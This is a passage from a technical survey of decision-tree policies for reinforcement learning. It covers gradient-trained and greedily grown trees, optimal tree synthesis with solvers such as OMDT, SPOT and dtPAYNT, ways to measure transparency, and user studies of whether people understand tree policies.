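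Training a tree directly is most useful when the network it would otherwise copy performs poorly. In LavaGap, a grid task in which the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, the network averaged 0.760 on the larger map, the tree distilled from it 0.799, and the tree trained directly with SYMPOL 0.953. When trained with A2C, a different policy-gradient algorithm, the network failed to learn the continuous version of MountainCar and scored 0. The trees distilled from it scored at most about 2, while SYMPOL scored 58.

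The trees can also show that a policy has learned the wrong task. In DistShift, another grid task, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and both stayed in the same place throughout training. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree had no rule for finding the goal. The agent instead followed the wall, by keeping an empty cell on its left, and avoided lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one might have expected from its tree. Networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have read this from their weights. After retraining with random positions, SYMPOL produced a tree with rules for finding the goal.

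Marton's 2026 thesis repeats the same scores on the control tasks, so it is not an independent replication. It adds that a million training steps took an average of 29 seconds for SYMPOL and 24 for a network. GradTree, the tree learner underlying SYMPOL, adjusts all of a tree's tests together, but the thesis shows that this does not guarantee a better tree than choosing them greedily, as CART does. On a set of complex prediction problems, many with a large number of variables, single trees trained by gradients averaged 0.725, slightly below CART's 0.749.

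### Growing a tree only when it pays

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) trains a tree without gradients. The tree starts as a single leaf that holds an estimated Q-value for each action. While the agent practises, the leaf also keeps separate estimates for the two halves into which each possible test would split its states. The value of a test is the expected gain in Q-value, averaged over the two halves and multiplied by the share of steps that reach the leaf.

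Suppose the best action in a leaf is "high", with a Q-value of 10. One possible test splits the leaf into two equally common groups of states. "High" has a Q-value of 12 in one group and 8 in the other, and is still the best action in both. The gains are 2 and −2, which average 0, so the test adds nothing. A second test also splits the leaf evenly. "High" has a Q-value of 14 in one group, but only 6 in the other, where "low" has 11. The gains are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. If 40% of all steps reach this leaf, the test's value is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0.

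Earlier tree-growing methods might have added the first test, because it makes the Q-values more accurate. Conservative Q-Improvement does not, because the test would not change any action. The algorithm adds a test only if its value exceeds a minimum, which is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step and resets after every addition. If the minimum starts at 10, a test with a value of 1.0 cannot be added for about 23,000 steps. This delay gives the estimates time to settle and allows a more valuable test to be added first.

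Roth and colleagues tested Conservative Q-Improvement on RobotNav, a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When tuned for return, the algorithm produced trees that averaged 20.2 nodes and a return of −18.6. Trees from an older method by Pyeatt averaged 194.2 nodes and a return of −75.7. When Pyeatt's method was limited to about 20 nodes, its return fell to −102.6. When tuned for size, Conservative Q-Improvement needed only seven nodes. Nine of ten runs then did about as well as the larger trees, and the tenth failed.

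This is a good result, but it comes from a single simulated task, with no network for comparison. Like CART, the algorithm never changes a test after adding it, so an early mistake stays at the top of the tree. It also works only with a fixed set of actions.

### Iterative Bounding MDPs

Topin and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2021, the Iterative Bounding MDP, which changes the task so that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm builds the tree as it acts. The policy receives only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, and it can use actions to narrow them.

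For the heating controller, the bounds might start at 10 to 30 °C for the room and −20 to 20 °C outdoors. The policy's first action is to test whether the room is at or below 20 °C. The room is at 17 °C, so its bounds narrow to 10 to 20 °C. The policy then tests whether it is 0 °C or colder outside. It is, so the outdoor bounds narrow to −20 to 0 °C. The policy then sets the heater to high, ten minutes pass, and the bounds return to their starting values. Each test earns a fixed reward lower than the best reward for a control action, which discourages needless tests.

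A program can read the tree directly from such a policy. It looks up the action for the starting bounds, and if that action is a test, it creates two branches, each with its own narrower bounds, and repeats the lookup in each. A branch ends when the policy chooses a heater setting.

Training is difficult because the policy must act without knowing the exact state, a condition called partial observability. If the policy knows only that a room is between 10 and 20 °C, it must treat rooms at 12 °C and 19 °C alike, even though the same setting affects them differently. Giving the policy the exact temperatures would remove the problem, but then its decisions would no longer form a tree. The policy also cannot use memory, because a tree's tests do not depend on earlier events, and it must always choose the same action for the same bounds. Unlike a standard MDP, a partially observable one may have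 no optimal policy that is both memoryless and deterministic.

Topin and colleagues' solution was to give the critic the full state during training and the policy only the bounds. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tested this on problems that should have been trivial. Each had 16 data points with two variables, and a tree of depth 2 could classify all of them correctly. The problems involved no control, because an answer did not affect the next data point. Neither PPO nor the related algorithm TRPO consistently found the best tree.

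To find out why, Kohler and colleagues built a version that computed every quantity exactly and stored the policy in a table. It found the best tree every time, but results became unreliable when they replaced either the exact Q-values or the policy table with a neural network. The approach therefore works in principle, and the approximations cause the failure. PPO often ended up with a tree that had no tests at all. A test helps only if good decisions follow it, and early in training they do not, so the algorithm learns to avoid tests before it learns to use them.

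Kohler and colleagues repaired the method for classification with an algorithm that adds up all its past value estimates, so that errors tend to average out. The repair relies on answers not affecting which data point comes next. A controller's actions do affect which states come next, and they describe that case as an open problem. Tables also grow quickly. HalfCheetah has 17 variables, so even with only midpoint tests and a limit of five tests per decision, there can be up to 34⁵, or about 45 million, different sets of bounds.

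### Formulas and programs

An algorithm can also search directly for readable policies other than trees. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work by Landajuela and others, who used reinforcement learning to search through short formulas. For cart-pole, they found the formula 10 × pole angle + pole angular velocity, which is easier to read than most of the trees above.

More recent methods ask a language model to write the policy as a program. A simulator runs each program and measures its return, and the language model then revises the best ones. This evolutionary search needs only the return, so the programs can contain hard thresholds. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) applies the idea to multi-player games. When a program crashes, it sends the error message back to the language model for repair. It rates working programs with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, and uses the three highest-rated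 programs as starting points for a later round.

*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports compact programs that people can inspect and edit, with a lower average reward than neural networks but better results on safety-critical measures. A language model was probably trained on many published controllers for standard exercises such as cart-pole, so success on those would be weak evidence of how well the method works on an unfamiliar machine. Unless the score penalizes length, the search will also keep a revision that adds twenty special cases and gains one point, so programs can grow long.

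## What is the best tree of a given size, and can that be proved?

On LunarLander, SYMPOL's trees scored 298 points less than the network. There may be no tree of that size that can land the craft well, or training may have missed one. In the first case, only a larger tree or a different kind of policy would help, while in the second a better training algorithm would be enough. The loss from the model class is the return lost even by the best policy of the permitted form and size, and the loss from the search is the further return lost because training did not find that policy.

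Separating the two requires knowing the best score that any tree of the given size can reach. For problems with a modest number of states, an optimisation solver can sometimes find that score and prove that it is the best possible.

### The policy and the tree in one program

Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), formulates the whole search as a mixed-integer linear program. A solver chooses numbers, some of which can only be 0 or 1, to maximise a weighted sum under linear conditions.

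The central quantity is x(s, a), the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. An action at step t counts as γᵗ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a heater simply alternates: the room is cold, high heat warms it, the heater goes off, and the room is cold again. The cold steps are 0, 2, 4 and so on, so x(cold, high) = 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … ≈ 5.26. For the warm steps, x(warm, off) = 0.9 + 0.729 + … ≈ 4.74. If a cold step earns −3 and a warm step −1, the return is 5.26 × (−3) + 4.74 × (−1), or about −20.5. In general, the solver maximises

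return = Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The values of x must also be consistent with how the system moves. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) · x(s′, a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under action a, and the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a. In words, the policy acts in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. The heater satisfies this, since 5.26 ≈ 1 + 0.9 × 4.74.

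With only these conditions, the solution is the best policy of any form, because each state can have its own action. OMDT adds variables and conditions that force the actions to follow a tree of fixed depth:

1. Each test uses exactly one variable and one threshold.
2. The chosen threshold determines the direction d(s, m) that state s takes at test m, with 0 for left and 1 for right.
3. Each leaf holds exactly one action.
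4. Each state takes the action of the leaf it reaches, which sets π(s, a) to 1 for that action and 0 for the others.
5. x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a), so x is zero for every action that the tree does not take.

Condition 4 needs a small trick, because "if the state goes left, then right, and the leaf holds this action" is a logical statement and the program allows only sums. For a leaf that lies left of test 1 and right of test 2, OMDT requires

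(1 − d₁) + d₂ + c − 2 ≤ π(s, a),

where c is 1 if the leaf holds action a. For a state that does go left and then right, the left side is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, which forces π(s, a) to be 1. If the state turns off elsewhere or the leaf holds another action, the left side is 0 or less and the condition has no effect. In condition 5, M is 1/(1 − γ), the total of all the x values and therefore more than any single one can exceed. It is 10 for the heater.

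Earlier methods for finding optimal prediction trees assume a fixed set of examples. In a controller, changing a threshold changes some actions, which changes how often the policy visits other states. The consistency condition ensures that the calculated return reflects those changes.

### How the solver reaches a proof

The solver first drops the requirement that the choices be 0 or 1, so that a test may be, for example, half "room ≤ 19 °C" and half "outdoors ≤ 0 °C". No real tree can do this, but the relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its best score is an upper bound on the score of any real tree.

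The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as trees that use a certain threshold at the root and trees that do not, and computes a bound for each. If it has already found a tree that scores 0.90 and the bound for a case is 0.88, it can discard the case without looking at any tree in it. The proof is complete when no remaining case has a bound above the score of the best tree found. Vos and Verwer accept a relative gap of less than 0.01% between that score and the highest remaining bound.

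OMDT is much faster than trying every tree. Vos and Verwer estimate that there are around 10¹⁰ possible depth-3 trees for their smallest problem, which has 16 states. OMDT found the best one and proved it optimal in two seconds. In the worst case, however, the time grows exponentially with the size of the program.

### Thirteen problems, two kinds of loss

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER, which distils a tree from a teacher, on 13 problems. The trees had a maximum depth of 3, so at most seven tests and eight leaves. VIPER's teacher was the exact optimal policy, which removes a weak teacher as an excuse. The scores are normalised returns after up to two hours, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the optimal policy of any form:

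| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proof finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
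| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid to a goal without falling into holes. A move "up" sends it left, up or right with equal probability. On the 4×4 grid, VIPER's tree scores 0.33 below the optimal policy. The best depth-3 tree scores 0.96, which is 0.04 below optimal, so the limit on tree size accounts for 0.04 of VIPER's loss and the failure of its search to find the best tree accounts for the other 0.29. Someone who saw only VIPER's score might attribute a 33% loss to the small tree size, rather than 4%.

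Vos and Verwer designed the XOR problem to make greedy tree learners fail. The right action depends on two variables in combination, so a test on either one alone does almost nothing to separate states that need different actions. A depth-3 tree can match the optimal policy, so VIPER's entire loss of 0.66 comes from its search, probably because CART picks one test at a time.

Frozen Lake 12×12 has a different difficulty. The teacher often travels through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER uses some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there. The tree is too simple to follow the teacher's route, so an agent using it rarely reaches that part. The tree also has too few leaves for the left-hand part, where the agent walks into holes. OMDT's tree uses its tests in the cells the agent visits.

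VIPER collects states that the student visits, but this does not fully solve the problem. Its dataset also keeps the states that the teacher visited in the first round, and its labels are the best actions for an agent that will act optimally from then on. A cell next to a hole may be safe for the teacher, which will also make the right move in the following cell, but dangerous for a small tree that has to take the same action in both. Running VIPER for longer would not fix this, because it optimises the wrong quantity. OMDT evaluates each tree by what that same tree will do next.

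Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT, but three of these are ties at 1.00. VIPER's lead of 0.01 on the second administrator problem is within the error. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER clearly wins, and it needed only 21 seconds. The optimization problem that OMDT has to solve there has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, and after five minutes OMDT's best tree was still slightly worse than random play. Vos and Verwer left the hardened soft trees of Silva and colleagues out of the comparison because they did no better than a random policy.

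### Is there no trade-off in small problems?

Vos and Verwer conclude that in small environments there is no trade-off between performance and interpretability. They base this on OMDT coming close to the optimal policy in eight of the 13 problems. The claim holds well in the seven problems where the solver finished its proof, since restricting the policy to a small tree loses at most 0.05 in each. The best tree for inventory management loses nothing, which is the most surprising of these results because the company can order 100 different quantities and an eight-leaf tree can use only eight of them.

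The other five problems score between 0.43 and 0.70, though they are not especially large. The administrator problem on a tree network has 128 states and a score of 0.70, while blackjack has 533 states and a perfect score. Problem size alone therefore doesn't explain where small trees do well.

The seven finished proofs are also a biased sample, because the solver is most likely to time out on problems where small trees perform poorly. No tree can score above 1, so a tree that reaches 1.00 is known to be optimal without further search, and this happened in five of the seven proofs. If the best tree scores only 0.7, the solver has to rule out every better score between 0.7 and 1, which takes far longer.

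When a solver stops before finishing, the best tree it has found sets a minimum for what trees of that size can score, and its bound sets a maximum. Suppose it stops with a tree that scores 0.68 and a bound of 0.90. The loss from the model class is then between 0.10 and 0.32, and the loss from the search is at most 0.22. Other methods can narrow the range by finding better trees. VIPER's tic-tac-toe tree scores 0.80 at the same depth, so at least 0.37 of OMDT's loss on that problem comes from the search, and the loss from the model class is at most 0.20. On Frozen Lake 12×12, OMDT's better tree likewise shows that at least 0.49 of VIPER's loss of 0.81 comes from the search. These results don't show how the remaining 0.32 divides between the search and the model class.

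### SPOT

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, tried to speed up the search by breaking OMDT's large program into a series of smaller ones. Their method follows policy iteration, a standard way to solve MDPs:

1. Start with any policy and compute its Q-values.
2. Find the tree that maximises Σ w(s) · Q(s, tree's action in s), where w(s) is a weight for each state.
3. Compute the Q-values of the new tree and return to step 2.
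4. After the last round, keep the tree with the highest return.

The sum in step 2 resembles Dpic's criterion, but Dpic takes its Q-values from a teacher and SPOT takes them from its own current tree. Since the Q-values stay fixed during a round, the choice in one state no longer affects the others. SPOT can therefore compute an upper bound with very little computation by choosing the best tree for each state separately and adding up the results. It splits cases only on the variables that describe the tree, whereas a standard solver may also split on variables for every state.

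For a single round on firewire, a 4,093-state model of a network protocol, SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 11,528 seconds. On tic-tac-toe and the tiger problem, neither finished within about four hours.

In exchange, SPOT gives up OMDT's main guarantee, because a finished round yields the best tree for the current Q-values, which may not be the tree with the best return. Xiong and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to the optimum if some tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy, so that restricting the model class loses nothing. The guarantee is weaker still in their experiments, because each round lasted at most five minutes and changed only about half of the tree's parameters, chosen at random.

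They ran both methods for an hour on nine problems with up to 7,958 states. At depth 3, SPOT beat OMDT on five and lost on four. At depth 4, it won on seven. These are four of the problems:

| Problem | OMDT, depth 3 | OMDT, depth 4 | SPOT, depth 3 | SPOT, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Firewire | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
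| wlan1, a wireless network | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any depth-3 tree can be turned into a depth-4 tree by adding redundant tests, so the best possible score cannot fall as depth increases. Yet OMDT's score falls in all four rows. On wlan1 it drops by 0.61, and the whole drop must come from the search failing to find the best tree. Anyone who trains trees of several sizes can apply this check, even without a finished proof of optimality.

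A second version of SPOT starts from the tree that OMDT finds in five minutes. On firewire at depth 3 it scored 0.64, so the near-zero scores in that row were also failures of the search. At depth 3 this version did worse than OMDT on three of the nine problems, including the tiger problem, where it scored 0.65, although Xiong and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" both OMDT and plain SPOT. Some of the reported gains are also small in absolute terms. An improvement of 506% on one problem is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003, and both trees are hardly better than random.

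### Tree synthesis with logic solvers

Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of hardware and software, have approached the same problem with other tools. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, present dtPAYNT, which works on whole families of trees:

1. Take all trees of a given depth as one family.
2. For each state, list the actions that at least one tree in the family takes there, and compute the best policy that uses only those actions. This policy need not be a tree, so its value is an upper bound for the family.
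3. If the bound is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the family.
4. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether some tree in the family reproduces the policy exactly. If one does, it is the best in the family.
5. If none does, split the family in two, for instance by dividing the range of one threshold, and treat each half in the same way.

One example is a slippery maze. The optimal policy needs 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 needs 13.3 steps. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner and acts badly there, but this adds little to the average because the robot seldom enters the corner. Halving the depth therefore adds half a step, about 4%, and this loss comes entirely from the model class.

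Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that finding the best tree of a fixed shape is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Their proof uses a chain of states in which each state has a different action that moves forward, and every other action leads to a dead end. A successful tree must therefore give each state its own leaf. Each useful test separates a group of three states from the rest, and the tree fits within the depth limit only if some of these groups cover all the states without overlapping. Deciding whether such groups exist is a known NP-complete problem.

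dtPAYNT handles larger problems than OMDT. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the two on 21 models, with tree depths from 1 to 8 and a 20-minute limit per run. On the ten smaller models, the two programs performed about equally well. On the 11 larger ones, which have up to about 10,000 states, OMDT never did better than dtPAYNT. On three of these, dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimal policy, while OMDT barely improved on a tree without any tests. But most runs of both programs hit the time limit, so most of these trees are good but not proved to be the best.

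### Exact copies and guaranteed losses

By contrast, dtControl takes a finished controller, stored as a table with an action for every state, and grows a tree until it matches the table in every state. The tree therefore earns the same return as the original controller, and dtControl needed less than two seconds on each of the 21 models. But it doesn't limit the size of the tree. For 3D navigation, dtControl's tree has 68 tests, while OMDT's has seven and earns the same return.

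An exact copy can be larger than necessary because a problem often has many optimal policies, and the copy preserves whichever one is in the table. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a case in which an optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the one their software computed did not fit in depth 5. Accepting a small loss in performance allows even smaller trees. On a model of a consensus protocol, dtPAYNT found a tree with ten tests that scored 0.93 and was about 38 times smaller than dtControl's exact copy.

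dtPAYNT can also shrink a large tree from dtControl one branch at a time. On a network model with 1.5 million states, this cut 236 tests to 22 at a cost of less than 1%. A follow-up by the same group and others, *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (2025), develops this into a method of its own, usually called dtNESt, for models too large for optimal tree learners.

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, let the user state the acceptable loss ε in advance. Their tool then works as follows:

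1. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities and expected rewards from a model, finds the optimal value and an optimal controller.
2. The tool looks for other actions that are equally good and removes states in which the choice hardly matters, for instance because the controller never reaches them.
3. It grows a tree greedily, much as CART does, and may stop before the states in a leaf all agree on an action.
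4. The model checker computes the exact value of the tree. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool grows a more detailed tree.
5. For trees of fewer than 50 nodes, it tries to replace tests with leaves, and keeps each replacement only if the total loss stays within ε.

In step 2, allowing every optimal action can produce a controller that never reaches its goal. Suppose a robot in either of two rooms can go straight to the exit or into the other room. Both actions are optimal in both rooms, because the robot can still leave from the other one. But a tree that chooses "other room" in both sends the robot back and forth forever. The tool therefore allows only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the robot closer to its goal, or lets the controller choose at random where all the actions are equally good.

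In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and on each move it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. A tree that copies the optimal controller exactly has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant decisions leaves 21 nodes and the same probability of success. If the user allows that probability to fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the resulting rule is easy to remember: go up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down.

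Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. With ε = 0.01, the best of its 12 settings gave trees of at most 15 nodes on 30 models, while dtPAYNT produced a tree of any size on only 15 models. The tool's trees were at most half the size of dtNESt's on 23 models.

On 18 models, the tree shrank to a single leaf. This result is due as much to the test problems as to the tool. In one model, several processes compete for a shared resource. The old version of dtControl needed 171,373 nodes to copy the controller, even though a simple rule can always steer one process to its target and the other choices make no difference. These one-leaf trees, like some of dtPAYNT's, rely on the convention that the controller picks an available action at random whenever the leaf's action is unavailable. This is harmless in a model where the choice does not matter, but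 an engineer has to be willing to build a machine that chooses at random in those cases.

The tool guarantees the loss but does not prove that the tree is the smallest with that loss. A finished OMDT run, by contrast, proves that no tree of the same depth earns more. For many users, a guaranteed loss is more useful. It also improves on pruning by trial runs, because the model checker counts every emergency in the model at its true probability. The tool can still delete the branch for an emergency that is rare enough. With ε = 0.01, the final tree may fail in one more run per hundred than the best controller.

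### What the proofs require

OMDT, SPOT, dtPAYNT and dtControl 2+ε all need a finite list of states and the probability of every transition. Designers of network protocols and board games can write these down, but LunarLander has continuous states, and its simulator only returns the next state for a given action. Dividing each variable into intervals gives a finite model, but any proof then applies to that model, not to the original task. With many variables, the list of states also becomes far too long. So for most standard control tasks, nobody knows how much of a tree's loss comes from the model class.

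*In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a partial exception, an algorithm that finds the tree that reaches a goal in the fewest steps, treating the system as a black box that it can only run. This works because the system is deterministic, so a single run from each starting state shows exactly what a tree will do. The algorithm searches through all trees systematically and uses the recorded runs to skip large numbers of them. The result is optimal for the given starting states and a fixed grid of thresholds. A finer grid might allow a better tree, but the number of trees to search grows exponentially.

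## How is transparency measured, and do people understand the trees?

Claims about the best tree of a given size depend on how researchers measure size. Vos and Verwer limited the depth of their trees, Bastani and colleagues counted nodes, and Ringer and Tokic counted leaves. They all use size as a stand-in for how well a person can understand the tree, which takes longer and costs more to measure.

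### Size, depth and path length

The numbers of nodes, tests and leaves are interchangeable measures of a tree's size. Depth, the length of the longest path, is a separate measure, but most decisions may take a shorter path. Averaging the number of tests per decision over the states the controller visits accounts for this.

These measures can rank two trees in opposite orders. Suppose one tree is balanced, with four tests on every path, and the other is a chain of nine tests, each of which either determines the action or passes the state to the next test. If the first test determines the action in 80% of decisions and the other 20% go through all nine, the chain averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 tests per decision. The chain is therefore deeper than the balanced tree but uses fewer tests on average.

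| Measure | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 31 | 19 |
| Leaves | 16 | 10 |
| Longest path | 4 | 9 |
| Average path | 4 | 2.6 |

The chain is smaller, but its longest path is more than twice as long. Its average path is shorter only while the rare states stay rare. If the machine starts spending half its time in them, the average rises to 5, even though the tree hasn't changed.

Counts also depend on whether anyone has removed redundant tests from the tree. Silva and colleagues list two leaves for their best cart-pole tree, but the tree they print in full is larger because it includes two such tests. None of these measures can compare a tree with a neural network, which has no leaves or branches to count.

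### Running time and program size

In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues proposed two measures that apply to any kind of policy. They object to earlier comparisons of speed because the software differed. One policy might run as a few fast array operations and another as a long sequence of steps, and the solvers that prove properties of trees are not the ones that prove properties of networks. Their own method puts every policy into the same form first:

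1. Rewrite the policy as a plain Python program that carries out every operation one after another, with no loops or array operations. They call this "unfolding".
2. Run the program on the same processors as the others for 100 episodes and measure the time per decision.
3. Measure the size of the program in bytes.

Running time is a proxy for the work of following one decision, and size is a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. Lipton distinguished these as two meanings of simulatability. For example, the unfolded program for the linear MountainCar policy, which has nine coefficients, uses six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons per decision.

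Unfolding was necessary. Without it, policies of the same kind received almost the same values even when one had many more parameters, so a large tree would have counted as no harder to read than a small one.

Kohler and colleagues then compared linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and networks on classic control tasks. Trees looked more transparent than networks when judged by running time, but a network could look more transparent by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The largest networks had hidden layers of only 16 units, so the size result doesn't show that the networks people normally train are more transparent than trees.

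The two measures can rank controllers differently, as a made-up example for MountainCar shows. A full tree with 64 leaves is quicker to follow than a network with two hidden layers of four units, because each decision takes six comparisons in the tree and 36 multiplications in the network. But the network is shorter to read in full, with 47 weights and offsets compared with the tree's 63 tests and 64 actions.

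The task also has a large effect on both measures. When Kohler and colleagues fitted a model to predict them from features of the task, the number of state variables accounted for 81% of the total feature importance for running time and 36% for size.

They also added up the running time over whole episodes, since a person who supervises a machine may have to follow one decision after another. This did not change the trade-offs they found. However, an Acrobot episode ends when the pendulum has swung up, so a policy that succeeds sooner makes fewer decisions and looks easier to follow by this measure.

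### What these measures miss

Running time probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to follow, because a processor multiplies about as fast as it compares. A person sees at once that 17 is below 19 but may need paper to multiply 22.592 by 0.02. Program size can even increase when a program becomes easier to read. For example, replacing `s[2]` with `pole_angle` makes the program clearer but adds six bytes each time.

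Neither measure depends on whether the variables mean anything. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man into a tree whose inputs are 16 numbers that another network computes from the screen. In one example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), feature 7 is 0 (below 1.97) and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08). These steps are easy to follow, but they don't show whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the decision into words, it could only report which features were above or below their thresholds. They acknowledge the problem, and their trees for LunarLander, which test speeds and angles, don't have it.

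The printed trees were cut to a depth of three so that people could read them, but returns were measured on the full trees. A claim that a policy is both readable and good has to refer to a single tree.

Kohler and colleagues note that their measures agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. This agreement gives some support for how the measures rank broad types of model, but it doesn't show that halving the running time halves the reader's effort, or at what size a tree becomes too big to understand. Ringer and Tokic, who relied on leaf counts, conclude that only user studies can show which measures match human understanding.

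### Can people predict what a tree will do?

For a long time researchers mostly assumed that people could understand the trees. Roth and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a tree of reasonable size with labelled variables lets a person understand a policy without watching it run. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objected that it was unclear how far this was true, because the 2019 work included no experiments with people.

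Silva and colleagues ran a user study with 15 participants and three policies for cart-pole: a tree, a rule list and a network. For each policy, participants received five states, worked out which action the policy would take in each, and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. They rated the tree and the rule list clearly higher than the network and finished faster with both. Silva and colleagues did not report how often the participants' answers were right.

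Their network was unusually easy to follow. It had no hidden layer or activation functions, which made it a linear policy, and they had simplified its weights to make the arithmetic easier. Participants saw the original version only afterwards, and consistently said they would have given up on it. The study is therefore good evidence that people find comparisons easier than weighted sums. Participants would presumably have done even worse with a deep network.

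Two other studies did measure correctness. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), 20 university students gave more correct answers with tree-based scheduling models than with networks, and took less time. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), participants worked out a simulated car's acceleration and lane changes from a tree, a written paragraph or a network, three times per model. The tree and the paragraph were easier to work through and quicker to check than the network. Information about the traffic situation sped people up with the network but slowed them slightly with the tree, perhaps because they could follow the tree without it.

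The largest study, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), compared different presentations of one policy. Its 231 participants, recruited online, watched four eight-second clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and chose the car's next actions from five options. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy in one of four forms: a tree, text generated from the tree, a simplified version of that text, or a program. People given the tree got about 1.1 more of the four questions right than those given the basic text, and about 1.3 more than those given the simplified text.

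All four descriptions contained the same rules, so they would be the same size by node count. The differences came from the presentation and also depended on the reader. One participant called the program "functionally useless". Among people with little computer-science experience, the simplified text did better relative to the tree and the program. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience.

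Outside control, the evidence that simple models are easier to understand is weaker. Bell and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in two real public-policy settings. They measured whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important variable, and asked how well people felt they understood the model. The supposedly interpretable models were no easier to understand than black boxes. They suggest that simple models have weaknesses too, and that more information about a model can confuse people.

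That result doesn't contradict the control studies, but it suggests a limit to them. A small tree is almost bound to be easier to work through by hand than a network's arithmetic. But someone who had watched the network drive for an hour might predict it quite well without any arithmetic, and the comparisons between trees and networks did not test this.

The evidence on control is thin. Only a handful of studies have tested tree policies with people, compared with the 27 works on such policies that Saulières lists, and all of these studies used games or simulations. They are not fully independent, since Gombolay is an author of both the cart-pole and the highway study. The trees were also small, and the cart-pole tree had only a few tests. In an earlier preprint of the highway study, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar,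 Silva and colleagues, 2021), people who wrote their own driving policies filled in a blank tree with 15 fields, which suggests the size the team considered manageable. Nobody in these studies had to read a tree close in size to the 769-node one that VIPER needed for a perfect score in Pong.

### Do people prefer and trust what they can predict?

In the highway study, people predicted the car's behavior best with the tree but rated the simplified text as more useful. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that being able to apply a description does not necessarily make people think better of it. This is a problem for studies that rely on opinion alone. For their 2024 work on programmatic trees, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 AI experts which of four Pong policies was the most interpretable, but told them they did not have to read the policies carefully, so the answers reflect how readable a policy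 looks at first glance.

Trust did not increase with understanding either, as none of the four descriptions significantly changed how much participants trusted the system. Before the task, some participants watched the car reach the finish line and others watched it crash, although the same policy drove it both times. The crash made people's attitude less favourable but affected neither their trust nor their predictions. Tambwekar and Gombolay suspect that a short simulation may not have made the stakes feel real, so people might respond differently to an actual car.

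Qian and colleagues had 50 participants answer four questions about the Ms. Pac-Man tree, then asked them about trust. In their method, people watch paired gameplay clips of the original network and a readable policy and rate their trust in each, but the trust measure they list for the experiment covers only the tree. That measure alone cannot show whether people trust a tree more than a network, and more trust would be an improvement only if the policy deserved it. The four questions also give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13, so a reader could not answer them from that tree.

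### Can people find a fault?

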